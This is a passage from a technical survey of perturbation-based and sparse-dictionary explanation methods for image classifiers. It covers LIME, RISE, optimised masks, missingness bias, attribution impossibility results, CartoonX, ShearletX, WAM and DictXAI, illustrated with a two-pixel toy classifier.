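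A linear model also cannot represent a score that depends on a combination of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the model fits the altered pictures and reporting this to the user. Even a model that fits well cannot explain some behaviour. For example, if a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", switching superpixels off cannot reveal that it is responding to the colour tone.

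### Why LIME is not sparse coding

LIME resembles sparse coding in that it uses LASSO and produces a short list of parts, but the two methods apply LASSO to different data. Sparse coding approximates the image's pixels without using the classifier, whereas LIME approximates the classifier's scores by a sum of on/off switches. LIME's limit K restricts how many superpixels enter a regression. LIME does not reconstruct the image or learn a dictionary.

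Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2020), in *Middle-Level Features for the Explanation of Classification Systems by Sparse Dictionary Methods*, object that LIME divides every image into a new set of superpixels, so different images have no common components. Superpixel 12 may cover part of a fox in one photograph and a patch of grass in the next. A dictionary atom is the same in every image, so one can compare explanations by checking whether it mattered in both photographs.

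### RISE

RISE, which produced the astronaut heatmap, needs neither superpixels nor a regression. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the picture by N random masks Mᵢ and average the masks, weighting each by the score of the masked picture:

S(p) = 1/(N × E[M]) × Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(p)

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, Mᵢ(p) is the mask's value at pixel p, and E[M] is the average mask value, here 0.5. If we ignore the masks' soft edges, S(p) estimates the average score of the pictures in which pixel p is visible.

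To make a mask, Petsiuk and colleagues fill a 7-by-7 grid with zeros and ones at random, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the picture, and shift it by a random amount. The coarse grid has 2⁴⁹ possible patterns, compared with 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ if each pixel of a 224-by-224-pixel image were masked separately, but it also limits the detail in the map. In one example, ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep.

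Only the differences between pixels' RISE scores carry information, and the scores are not shares of the class score. In the two-pixel example, both pixels get 1, because the class score is 1 whenever either of them is visible. A third pixel that the classifier ignored would get 0.75, the average class score over all masks. With a limited number of masks, some differences between pixels arise by chance, and Petsiuk and colleagues show maps in which this noise is visible in the background.

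### Masks found by optimisation

Instead of averaging many random masks, one can search for a single good one. In the "deletion game" of Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, the mask m has a value between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept) at each pixel. The search minimises

λ Σ(1 − m(p)) + f(x with mask m)

In the deletion objective, the first term penalises deleted area and the second penalises a high score. The "preservation game" instead minimises λ Σ m(p) − f(x with mask m) to find the smallest area that keeps the score high.

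The deletion and preservation games produce different masks for the two-pixel picture. With a black replacement and λ below 0.5, the best deletion mask removes both pixels. The best preservation mask keeps the equivalent of one pixel, which can be the left one, the right one or half of each. A user who saw only a mask that kept one pixel might conclude that the other did not matter.

The search uses gradient descent, so in practice it needs the network's gradients. It can also get stuck. The gradient of the score is zero at (1, 1), the unmasked picture, so a search that started there would never move. Fong and Vedaldi instead start from a central circle large enough to suppress 99% of the score.

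An unrestricted search for a mask tends to find patterns that fool the network instead of deleting evidence. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp marks in the sky but left the pole intact. Fong and Vedaldi counter this with a coarse mask, a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values, and small random shifts. These restrictions assume that the evidence forms smooth, fairly large regions, and the method did poorly on very small objects.

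The mask is an edit to the picture, so users can check it by hand. For the label "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring each object separately confirmed that the spoon mattered more than the jar. Fong and Vedaldi looked through some of ImageNet's chocolate-sauce pictures, which seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

The choice of λ is arbitrary, because no common unit relates area to score. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi therefore fix the area in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) and search for the mask with that area that gives the highest score. They repeat this for several areas and report the smallest mask that reaches a chosen score. For a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the full picture.

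### The number of model runs

The next table shows the computation typically needed for one image and one class. The occlusion, LIME and RISE rows use Petsiuk and colleagues' settings, and the Shapley row is an illustration.

| Method | Setting | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 64-pixel square, moved 8 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image | about 440 |
| LIME | 1,000 altered pictures | 1,000 |
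| RISE | 7-by-7 masks | 4,000 for VGG-16, 8,000 for ResNet50 |
| Shapley sampling | 50 regions, 100 orders | 5,100 |
| Optimised mask, Fong and Vedaldi | 300 steps | about 300, each with a backward pass |
| Optimised masks, Fong and colleagues | 1,600 steps for each of 6 areas | 9,600, each with a backward pass |

The plain gradient needs one forward and one backward pass. Random-mask methods can process many masked images in parallel, but optimisation methods must run their steps one after another. Using fewer, larger regions reduces the computation needed for Shapley sampling but gives a coarser map.

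### What replaces the hidden region

All these methods depend on the replacement removing information without adding any. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, show that this can fail badly. When they blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet50 labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts were missing. When they took many ImageNet pictures and blacked out a random half of each in small squares, the labels shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", because the network was responding to the pattern of black squares.

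This error also affects the maps. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps for ResNet50 with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. The maps agreed little more than random ones did. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example in which masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed the predicted label from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. A map based on such scores could mark healthy tissue as evidence for a tumour.

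Vision transformers let patches be removed more cleanly, because they process an image as a set of patch tokens and can run with some of them missing. When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens instead of painting patches black, the transformer kept the label "flatworm" or chose something similar, such as "sea slug". LIME needs no replacement colour when tokens are dropped. The brain-scan classifier was also a vision transformer, but it didn't get this benefit because its patches were painted black. Convolutional networks need a complete image. Retraining them on partly masked images reduces the bias, but the maps then explain the retrained network, not the original one.

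Another remedy is to fill the gap with realistic content. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) combines LIME with a generative model that paints over the hidden superpixels, and enlarges the painted area so that no outline of the object remains. It reports better explanations than standard LIME produces. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) warns that the generative model's effect is hard to separate from the classifier's. If the generative model paints the same kind of object back in, the classifier's score may hardly change even though the region was important. Plain fills are not neutral either, since a ResNet assigned some supposedly blank images to a class with high confidence.

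Correcting the classifier's scores for masked pictures takes less computation. Sridhar and colleagues add a linear layer to the classifier's output and train it so that a masked picture gets the same label as the original. By their measure, this improved the LIME and Shapley maps of brain scans. However, the training also pushes the classifier to keep the original label when the mask has removed the evidence for it, and the maps describe the corrected classifier rather than the original one.

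In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) divide the raw scores by a number that depends on how much of the picture is hidden. This makes the probabilities more reliable without changing the order of the classes. It could lower the confidence in "healthy" for the masked brain scan but could not restore "tumor" as the top label.

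### What complete attributions cannot reveal

Even with a perfect replacement value, an attribution can leave basic questions about the classifier unanswered. A second two-pixel classifier, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), needs both pixels and, like the first, gives the picture (1, 1) a score of 1. The table shows each pixel's attribution under the two classifiers, with black as the reference.

| Method | Either pixel is enough | Both pixels are needed |
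|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| RISE | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Occlusion's values for the second classifier add up to 2, twice the score, because each pixel gets full credit for a joint effect. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients add up to the score, but they give each pixel 0.5 for both classifiers. Dimming one pixel by 0.1 leaves the first classifier's score at 1 and lowers the second's to 0.9, so a user cannot tell from an attribution of 0.5 whether a small change to the pixel would affect the score.

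Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this for every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Complete means the same as it does for Integrated Gradients, except that when there are several references, it uses their average score. Linear means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function and its own reference values. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

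The theorem concerns a user who knows the attribution and wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that the score rises or falls as one pixel gets slightly brighter. Let sensitivity be the probability that the user accepts the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity the probability that the user keeps the first when that is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. Then

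specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin achieves equality, so the attribution gives no guaranteed advantage over guessing.

The proof requires the reference to have values outside the small range of brightness that the question is about, as a black image usually does. It also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of moderate size are. The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the picture, then bends the function between there and the reference to give the attribution any desired value. Models with opposite behaviour near the picture can therefore have the same attribution.

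The theorem limits what a user can infer from an attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* wrongly summarises it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, RISE or optimised masks, though Bilodeau and colleagues point out that nobody has established mathematically when the mask-based methods are reliable.

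A worst-case theorem may not describe how attributions perform on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three image collections, including MNIST. They tested whether attributions could predict if brightening a pixel would raise the score, and if the score was unusually sensitive to that pixel. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to chance. On tabular data with far fewer inputs, the last three sometimes did much better. The image tests concerned single pixels, so they are weaker evidence against maps read only for broad regions.

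*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions of correlated inputs, and argues for attributing the score to groups of inputs instead. In the two-pixel example, the pair would get the full score of 1 under either classifier. This avoids dividing the score arbitrarily between the pixels, but still does not show whether one pixel would have been enough.

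Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model. For example, to find out whether a classifier relies on a watermark, one can vary the watermark's pixels and see whether the score changes. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on ten pixels with more than 90% probability and no false alarms, where a dependence means that the output changes by more than 1% when the pixel values shift by 5%. The calculation assumes a limit on how fast the score can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the test is practical only for questions about a few pixels or regions.

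## Sparse codes of the image itself

Occlusion and LIME hide everything inside a square or superpixel. Writing the picture as a sum of atoms makes it possible to remove a single stroke or edge and leave the rest of the area in place. The methods that do this differ in how they use the classifier. In Explanation Maximization, the classifier influences the code. CartoonX, ShearletX and the Wavelet Attribution Method compute the coefficients with a fixed formula and use the classifier to decide which ones matter. DictXAI computes a LASSO code without the classifier, then divides the class score among the atoms.

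### Explanation Maximization

A group at the University of Naples introduced Explanation Maximization in 2019. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, in *Explaining classification systems using sparse dictionaries*, look for a code that uses few atoms, stays close to the image and makes the classifier confident of its label. Given a dictionary D and the predicted class c, they choose the code α that maximises

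log P(c | Dα) − λ₁‖Dα − x‖² + λ₂S(α), with every coefficient at least zero

P(c | Dα) is the probability of class c when the classifier receives the reconstruction Dα instead of the image x. The second term penalises distance from the image, and S measures how sparse the code is. The procedure has four steps:

1. Learn the dictionary from training images with Hoyer's version of NMF, which lets the user set the sparseness of the atoms and the codes.
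2. Start from a random code and use gradient ascent to increase the first two terms.
3. After each step, set negative coefficients to zero and restore the chosen sparseness.
4. When the code stops changing, show the atoms with the largest coefficients.

The size of a coefficient serves as the atom's importance, but an atom can get a large coefficient either because it raises the probability of the class or because it covers a large part of the picture. When the classifier is already nearly certain, log P is close to its maximum of 0 and hardly changes with the code. The other two terms then determine the result, which is an ordinary sparse code of the image. In the two-pixel example, if we treat the score min(x₁ + x₂, 1) as a probability, every picture near (1, 1) has probability 1, so the classifier has no influence on the final code.

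Apicella and colleagues describe the method as model-agnostic. However, gradient ascent needs the classifier's gradient, or an estimate of it from many extra runs.

The experiments used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes. The network correctly labelled 98.86% of the MNIST test images and 91.43% of the Fashion-MNIST ones. Each dictionary had 200 atoms for images of 784 pixels, so it was not overcomplete. The atoms with the largest coefficients included curves for a "3", straight lines for a "7", and sleeves for a shirt. When the researchers set the sparseness very low, no coefficient stood out and they could not tell which atoms to show.

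They judged these results by eye, on a handful of correctly classified images, and left measurements and tests with people for later work. Such inspection is weak evidence of faithfulness, especially for Fashion-MNIST, where they learned a separate dictionary for each class. A dictionary learned only from shirts can explain the label "shirt" only with parts of shirts, even if the classifier responded to something else.

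Similar atoms can also share the influence of a single part, so that each looks less important than the part is. In 2020 Apicella and colleagues therefore grouped the 200 atoms into 25 clusters and kept one atom from each. Across ten random images, the average distance between the atoms in an explanation rose from 2.3 to 2.8. The explanations became less repetitive, but 25 atoms can describe fewer details than 200.

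### Why not another class?

The same search can help explain why the classifier did not choose a different label. Apicella and colleagues run it twice on one image, once for the predicted class and once for an alternative, and compare the two sets of atoms. Because the second code must still stay close to the image, its atoms suggest what the image would need to get the other label.

When the image was a "4" and the alternative was a "9", the second set included a horizontal line at the top that would close the loop of a 9. When the image was a T-shirt and the alternative was a jumper, long sleeves replaced short ones. A saliency map cannot easily show these changes because it can only mark places in the existing image.

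Other comparisons were harder to interpret. When a sneaker was compared with a sandal, the leading atoms were the same but in a different order, which the researchers took as a sign that the sole mattered more for a sandal. The atoms could also reflect what jumpers or sandals look like in the training data more than what the classifier uses to recognise them. A direct check would be to add the proposed sleeves to the T-shirt and run the classifier on the result.

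### CartoonX

A wavelet is a small wave confined to one place. A wavelet dictionary contains copies of it at many positions and sizes, in horizontal, vertical and diagonal orientations. It usually has as many atoms as the image has pixels, and the atoms are at right angles to each other, so every image has exactly one code and no residual. Each coefficient is the dot product of the image with an atom. For two pixels, the simplest wavelet dictionary has an average atom (0.707, 0.707), which is the diagonal atom from the earlier example, and a difference atom (0.707, −0.707). The image (1, 1) has coefficients 1.41 and 0.

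Photographs tend to have sparse wavelet codes because a smooth area needs only a few large-scale atoms. Edges and textures need many small ones. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, use this in CartoonX, which searches for a small set of wavelet coefficients that is enough to preserve the classifier's output. If zⱼ is the coefficient of atom dⱼ, the method finds mask values mⱼ between 0 and 1 that minimise

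E[(f(x) − f(y))²] + λ Σⱼ mⱼ, where y = Σⱼ (mⱼzⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)vⱼ)dⱼ

Here f is the probability of the predicted class, and E is the average over random values vⱼ that replace the masked coefficients. Each vⱼ comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the image's own coefficients at that scale. The first term measures the distortion of the output, and the second penalizes every coefficient kept. CartoonX makes the same rate-distortion trade-off as lossy image compression, but it keeps the coefficients needed to preserve the classifier's output rather than the image's appearance.

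The search starts with every coefficient kept and takes 2,000 gradient steps, each using 64 noisy copies of the image. This requires 128,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier. Even with 16 copies per step, an explanation took 45 seconds, compared with about half a second for Integrated Gradients on the same graphics processor.

The result is a simplified picture, which users should not read as a heatmap. Fine detail needs many coefficients, so detail that remains probably matters to the classifier. A blurred area needs very few, so it may remain even if it doesn't matter. In a photograph labelled "basketball", the player and the basket stayed sharp while the crowd blurred. The final picture also differs from those the classifier scored during the search, because it is greyscale and has zeros where the search used noise.

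Kolek and colleagues consider the method most useful for explaining a classifier's mistakes. MobileNetV3-Small, a compact network, gave the label "diaper" to a photograph of a man holding a dog. In the CartoonX picture, the man seems to be holding a baby, which might mean that the network associates this pose with babies and babies with diapers. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on what a person sees in a blurred shape. Kolek and colleagues also show pictures, including ones labelled "vulture" and "cliff", in which they could not recognise anything useful.

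### False edges and ShearletX

Masks can also create patterns that are not in the original image, as Fong and Vedaldi found with unrestricted pixel masks. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph of a barn in which a pixel mask created new edges that formed an extra barn. The classifier responds to the false barn, so the mask scores well without explaining the original label.

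Forcing the mask to be smooth prevents this, but a smooth mask cannot separate things that overlap, such as a harp and the child playing it. ShearletX avoids the smoothness requirement by masking shearlet coefficients. Shearlets are elongated atoms that can point in many directions, so describing a long edge takes fewer shearlets than wavelets. Its objective is similar to CartoonX's but also penalizes the total brightness of the explanation. CartoonX tends to leave blurred areas because they take few coefficients to represent, and the brightness penalty removes them unless the classifier relies on them.

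To measure false edges, Kolek and colleagues run an edge detector on the original image and on the explanation, then calculate a hallucination score:

HS = (edge pixels in the explanation that are not edge pixels in the image) / (edge pixels in the image)

A score of 0.2 means the false edges amount to 20% of the edges in the original. On 500 ImageNet pictures classified by ResNet18, unrestricted pixel masks scored extremely high and smooth masks scored near zero. ShearletX scored somewhat higher than the smooth masks but far lower than the unrestricted ones.

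They also prove that a mask on shearlet coefficients cannot create new edges in an idealised image with unlimited resolution. As the atoms get smaller, the coefficients shrink slowly at an edge but very quickly in a smooth area. Multiplying them by mask values between 0 and 1 cannot make them shrink more slowly, so a smooth area stays smooth. A similar theorem holds for wavelets. Real images have limited resolution, which is why the measured scores are low but not zero.

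Neither the theorem nor the score rules out a false object made of real edges. MobileNetV3-Small labelled a photograph of hangers as a crab, and ShearletX kept edges that together look like a crab. Kolek and colleagues conclude that the method reveals the crab shape the classifier detected. They may be right, but a photograph with many edges allows many selections, and all of them would have a hallucination score of zero.

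A second measure divides the share of the class probability that an explanation retains by the share of the image's information that it retains. ShearletX did better than smooth masks and wavelet masks on all three versions of this measure. On one version, however, the unrestricted pixel masks scored highest, so explanations with false edges can score well, and the measure should be read alongside the hallucination score.

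ShearletX uses 49 coefficients for each pixel and colour channel, so its dictionary is highly overcomplete. An explanation took 54 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for the same method with wavelets. Like CartoonX, ShearletX does not rank the atoms it keeps or divide the class score among them.

### The Wavelet Attribution Method

Attribution methods can assign each wavelet its own score. An early version, in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023), applies random masks to regions of the wavelet code and records the classifier's output. It then estimates how much of the variation in the output involves each region, either alone or together with others.

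Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, use gradients instead. In their Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), the slope of the score along an atom is the dot product of that atom with the ordinary pixel gradient:

∂f/∂zⱼ = dⱼ · ∇f(x)

This takes one backward pass. WAM can also average the slopes over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, or along a path from zero coefficients, as Integrated Gradients does. Because the wavelet transform is linear, that path is the same straight line ordinary Integrated Gradients follows from a black image. WAM therefore averages the same slopes and divides the same total among wavelets instead of pixels. In the two-pixel example, the average atom gets the full score of 1, whereas each pixel would get 0.5.

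Switching from pixels to wavelets can greatly change scores on deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add parts of an image in order of importance. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures classified by EfficientNet, a convolutional network, Integrated Gradients scored 0.113 on both tests with pixels. With wavelets, it scored 0.049 on deletion, where lower is better, and 0.447 on insertion, where higher is better. Schnake and colleagues caution that such tests assume that every method uses the same kind of unit. Part of the gain may therefore reflect how well a few wavelets can represent a picture.

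WAM can also show which scales the classifier relies on. Kasmi and colleagues added up the importance of the wavelets at each scale over 1,000 explanations. An ordinary ResNet relied more on fine detail than did versions trained to resist adversarial changes, which agrees with earlier studies that filtered the images. A pixel heatmap cannot show this directly, because fine texture and coarse outline occupy the same pixels.

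### DictXAI

A fixed transform limits the explanation to the shapes it contains. DictXAI, the method of Schnake and colleagues, accepts any dictionary whose atoms have the same format as the image, including one learned from data. It first solves the LASSO problem to get a sparse code. To avoid explaining the inexact reconstruction instead of the original, it keeps the residual as an extra atom d₀ with a coefficient fixed at 1:

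x = d₀ + α₁d₁ + … + α_K d_K

The sum is exactly the original image, so the prediction does not change. An attribution method can then treat the coefficients as the classifier's inputs. Schnake and colleagues give formulas for the relevance Rⱼ of atom j under three methods:

- **Occlusion:** Rⱼ = f(x) − f(x − αⱼdⱼ), the drop in the score when one subtracts the atom's contribution from the image.
- **Integrated Gradients:** Rⱼ = αⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂αⱼ dt, the atom's coefficient times its average slope while all coefficients grow from zero to their final values.
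- **LRP:** Rⱼ = Σᵢ (αⱼdⱼ(i) / x(i)) Rᵢ, where each pixel i passes its own relevance Rᵢ to the atoms in proportion to what they contribute to its value.

A pixel can be nearly black because the contributions of two atoms cancel. The LRP formula divides by the pixel's small value, which can give the two atoms large shares of the pixel's relevance with opposite signs. Schnake and colleagues suggest merging the dictionary with the network's first layer, which allows more stable versions of LRP.

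The Naples group had proposed the LRP version of this idea in *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2020). The paper puts the dictionary in front of the network as an additional linear layer, with the coefficients as inputs, the atoms as weights and the reconstruction error as a constant. LRP then passes relevance back through the classifier to the atoms. DictXAI makes the residual an atom, so it also shows how much of the score the dictionary does not account for.

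Apicella and colleagues compared this approach with Explanation Maximization on photographs of facial expressions. When they overwrote the top-ranked parts with random pixels, the score fell further with the new method's ranking than with Explanation Maximization's. They argue that Explanation Maximization may miss the real reasons for a decision because it uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2022) presents a later version that replaces the dictionary with the decoder of any suitable autoencoder and allows relevance methods other than LRP.

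### Conservation and stability

Schnake and colleagues claim two formal properties for DictXAI. The first is conservation, which means that the relevances of all the atoms and the residual add up to the class score. DictXAI inherits this from the attribution method, so it holds for suitable versions of LRP but not for occlusion. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients explain how the score differs from that of a reference picture. Here the reference has every coefficient set to zero, including the residual's, which makes it black if black is stored as 0. The relevances therefore add up to the full score only if the reference scores zero, and the problem of choosing a reference remains.

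The second property is stability, which means that a small change to the image should change the explanation only a little. The slope of the score along an atom is the dot product of the atom and the pixel gradient, as in WAM. If the pixel gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two images, the slope along atom dⱼ changes by at most L‖dⱼ‖ times that distance. For atoms of length 1, the slope is therefore at least as stable as the pixel gradient.

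This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because no finite L holds at the kinks of max(0, z), where the gradient jumps. The proof also covers only the slope, but the relevance depends on the coefficient too. Schnake and colleagues show that, under standard conditions on the dictionary, sufficiently small changes to the image don't change which atoms are used. But when atoms resemble each other, those changes may have to be very small.

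### Learned and Gabor dictionaries

Schnake and colleagues compared two kinds of dictionary for MNIST. They learned one, with 800 atoms, by training a small autoencoder, but computed the codes with LASSO instead of the encoder. Most of the atoms they show look like short pen strokes.

The other dictionary consists of Gabor filters, which are striped patches that fade out from the centre. It has 20 orientations, 20 sizes and 25 positions, plus one uniform atom for overall brightness, which makes 10,001 atoms. On 1,000 test images with λ = 0.001, the learned dictionary had a mean squared error of 0.017. The Gabor dictionary had an error of 0.032, despite having over 12 times as many atoms. The comparison used the same λ for both dictionaries but did not fix the number of atoms in each code, so the two sets of codes may not be equally sparse.

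Every atom in the Gabor dictionary comes with a description, such as "vertical, narrow, upper left", whereas someone has to look at the shape of a learned atom and decide what to call it. For the digits 5 to 9, Schnake and colleagues averaged the relevance of all Gabor atoms with the same position and orientation and plotted the result as a grid, with a plot of the average coefficients beside it. The coefficients show which strokes the digits contain, and the relevance shows which of those strokes affected the score.

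### Removing an atom from the two-pixel picture

The classifier min(x₁ + x₂, 1) gives the picture (1, 1) a score of 1, and removing either pixel leaves the score unchanged. With λ = 0.1, LASSO codes the picture as 1.31 times the diagonal atom, with a residual of 0.07 at each pixel. Subtracting the atom's contribution leaves only the residual, which scores 0.14. The atom's occlusion importance is therefore 0.86, compared with 0 for each individual pixel.

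The result depends on the dictionary, as the table shows. The last row replaces the diagonal atom with two near-copies, (0.719, 0.695) and (0.695, 0.719), which LASSO uses equally.

| Parts available | Part removed | Remaining picture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels, no dictionary | Left pixel | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Left, right and diagonal atoms | Diagonal atom | (0.07, 0.07) | 0.14 |
| Left and right atoms only | Left atom | (0.1, 1) | 1 |
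| Left and right atoms and two near-copies of the diagonal | One near-copy | (0.53, 0.54) | 1 |

The advantage disappears without the diagonal atom, because each remaining atom covers one pixel and the other pixel is enough to keep the score at 1. It also disappears with two near-copies of the diagonal atom, because either copy alone can have the same effect as both. Occluding atoms handles redundant pixels only if a single atom covers them all.

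Integrated Gradients is less sensitive to this. With the original three atoms, it assigns 0.93 to the diagonal atom and 0.07 to the residual, which add up to 1. With the near-copies, it assigns 0.46 to each. The plain gradient is zero for every atom because it is zero for both pixels, so using a dictionary does not solve the saturation problem.

The atom also cannot show how the two pixels work together. The second classifier, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), needs both pixels, and removing the diagonal atom lowers its score from 1 to 0. The first classifier's score also drops by a large amount, although that classifier does not need both pixels.

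### What a dictionary of image parts assumes

All these methods assume that an image is a sum of parts. Schnake and colleagues also apply DictXAI to mass spectra of mixed bacteria, where this is nearly true because the signal is roughly the sum of the spectra of the individual species. It is also true of the artificial watermarks they added to MNIST digits. In a photograph, however, objects cover one another, so subtracting the atoms that make up a dog's leg does not reveal the grass behind it, and the classifier may respond to the strange patch that remains.

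Subtraction can produce impossible pixel values. The earlier code for the picture (1, 0) was 1.41 times the diagonal atom minus 1 times the right-pixel atom. Removing the diagonal atom leaves (0, −1), where the right pixel is darker than black. Non-negative atoms and codes reduce this problem, but the residual can still be negative.

A dictionary also treats a part that has moved as a different part. The left-pixel and right-pixel atoms show the same dot in two places, but nothing in the code connects them. A pen stroke that moves by a few pixels or bends slightly is also treated as a new part, so a dictionary needs many versions of each shape. Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that the number of atoms needed can grow exponentially with input size. They suggest building large dictionaries from smaller, separable components, for example in a hierarchy. MNIST digits are small and centred,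 so good results on them are weak evidence that the method would work on photographs, where an object can appear anywhere and at any angle.

The residual can determine the classifier's decision even when the reconstruction looks good to a person, because the classifier may respond to faint patterns that the dictionary does not contain. The size of the residual also depends on λ. In the two-pixel example, removing the diagonal atom leaves a score of 1.41λ, up to a maximum of 1. Once λ reaches 0.71, removing the atom no longer changes the score. If an attribution method attributes a large share of the score to the residual, the user at least knows that the named atoms do not explain the prediction. CartoonX and WAM have no residual, but they can only use the atoms of a fixed transform.

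Similar atoms can replace each other after a tiny change in the image. With the two near-copies of the diagonal atom and λ = 0.1, LASSO uses 0.66 of each for the picture (1, 1). If the left pixel brightens by 0.02 and the right one darkens by 0.02, LASSO uses 1.31 of the first copy and none of the second. After the opposite change, it uses only the second copy. All three pictures look the same and have a score of 1, but their explanations list different atoms. A user who compared two photographs by their atoms could mistake this for a difference in the classifier's strategy.

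The code can also contain atoms that the classifier does not use. The attribution step can detect an atom that has no effect, because removing it leaves the score unchanged. An atom that merely overlaps with what the classifier uses is harder to detect. For a classifier that uses only the left pixel, removing the diagonal atom lowers the score from 1 to 0.07, so occlusion attributes importance to an atom that also includes the unused right pixel. Explanation Maximization lets the classifier influence the choice of atoms, but it too chooses them only from a dictionary learned without the classifier.

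## Sparse codes of the network's hidden activations

A dictionary of image parts describes the picture, so its atoms may have little to do with what the classifier computes. Coding the activations of a hidden layer starts instead from numbers that the classifier itself uses. To do this, one cuts the network in two at that layer:

f(x) = h(g(x))

The first part of the network, g, turns the picture x into a list of activations a = g(x), and the second part, h, turns those activations into class scores. Since the score depends on the picture only through a, a code that reproduces a exactly contains all the information that determines the score. It may also contain a good deal that doesn't affect the score. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a St Bernard. Describing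 the photograph's activations may require a "grass" atom, even though the grass may contribute little to the label.

### More directions than neurons

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the simplest approach, treating each neuron as a part, fails. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025), this has led researchers to look for concepts in patterns across many neurons.

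The linear representation hypothesis offers a reason for the mixed responses: a network may store more directions than it has neurons. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version. The activations of a layer with m neurons are a weighted sum of p atoms of length 1, under three conditions:

- **Overcompleteness:** p is much larger than m.
- **Near-orthogonality:** the dot product of any two different atoms is at most ε in size, where ε is small.
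- **Sparsity:** each input uses at most k atoms, where k is much smaller than p.

A layer with two neurons shows why the conditions depend on each other. Suppose it stores three atoms at 120 degrees to one another, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation changes with all three, so no single description fits it. To estimate how much of an atom is present, one takes its dot product with the activations and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose also that each atom present has a coefficient of 1. If only the first atom is present, the estimates are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present, each gets an estimate of only 0.5. If all three are present, they cancel and both neurons' activations are zero.

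Atoms interfere less when their directions are closer to perpendicular. A layer of n neurons can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. A large layer could therefore represent far more atoms than it has neurons, provided that few atoms are active at once.

This remains a hypothesis about trained networks. The experiment with the elephant and the pink ball supported one part of it, that activations are additive, but did not test the three conditions.

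### One equation for four methods

Fel, Boutin and colleagues show that the main methods for extracting atoms from activations solve the same problem under different constraints. Run n pictures through g and stack their activations as the rows of a table A. Each method then looks for a table of codes U and a dictionary V that minimise

‖A − UVᵀ‖²

Each row of U is the code of one picture, and each column of V is an atom. The table lists the constraints.

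| Method | Constraint | Code of one picture |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, used in ACE (Automatic Concept Extraction) | Each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Exactly one atom |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The atoms are at right angles | Usually all atoms, with either sign |
| NMF, used in CRAFT | U and V have no negative entries | Some of the atoms, which can only add up |
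| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A neural network computes U from A, with at most K nonzero entries per row | At most K atoms |

The constraints determine what an explanation can express. Clustering replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster, so it cannot describe a picture as "dirt" plus "ski pants". PCA reconstructs the activations better than any other method with the same number of atoms, but it finds directions in which the pictures differ, so it may miss a dog's head if every picture of the class contains one. Its reconstructions can also contain negative values, even for a layer whose activations are never negative.

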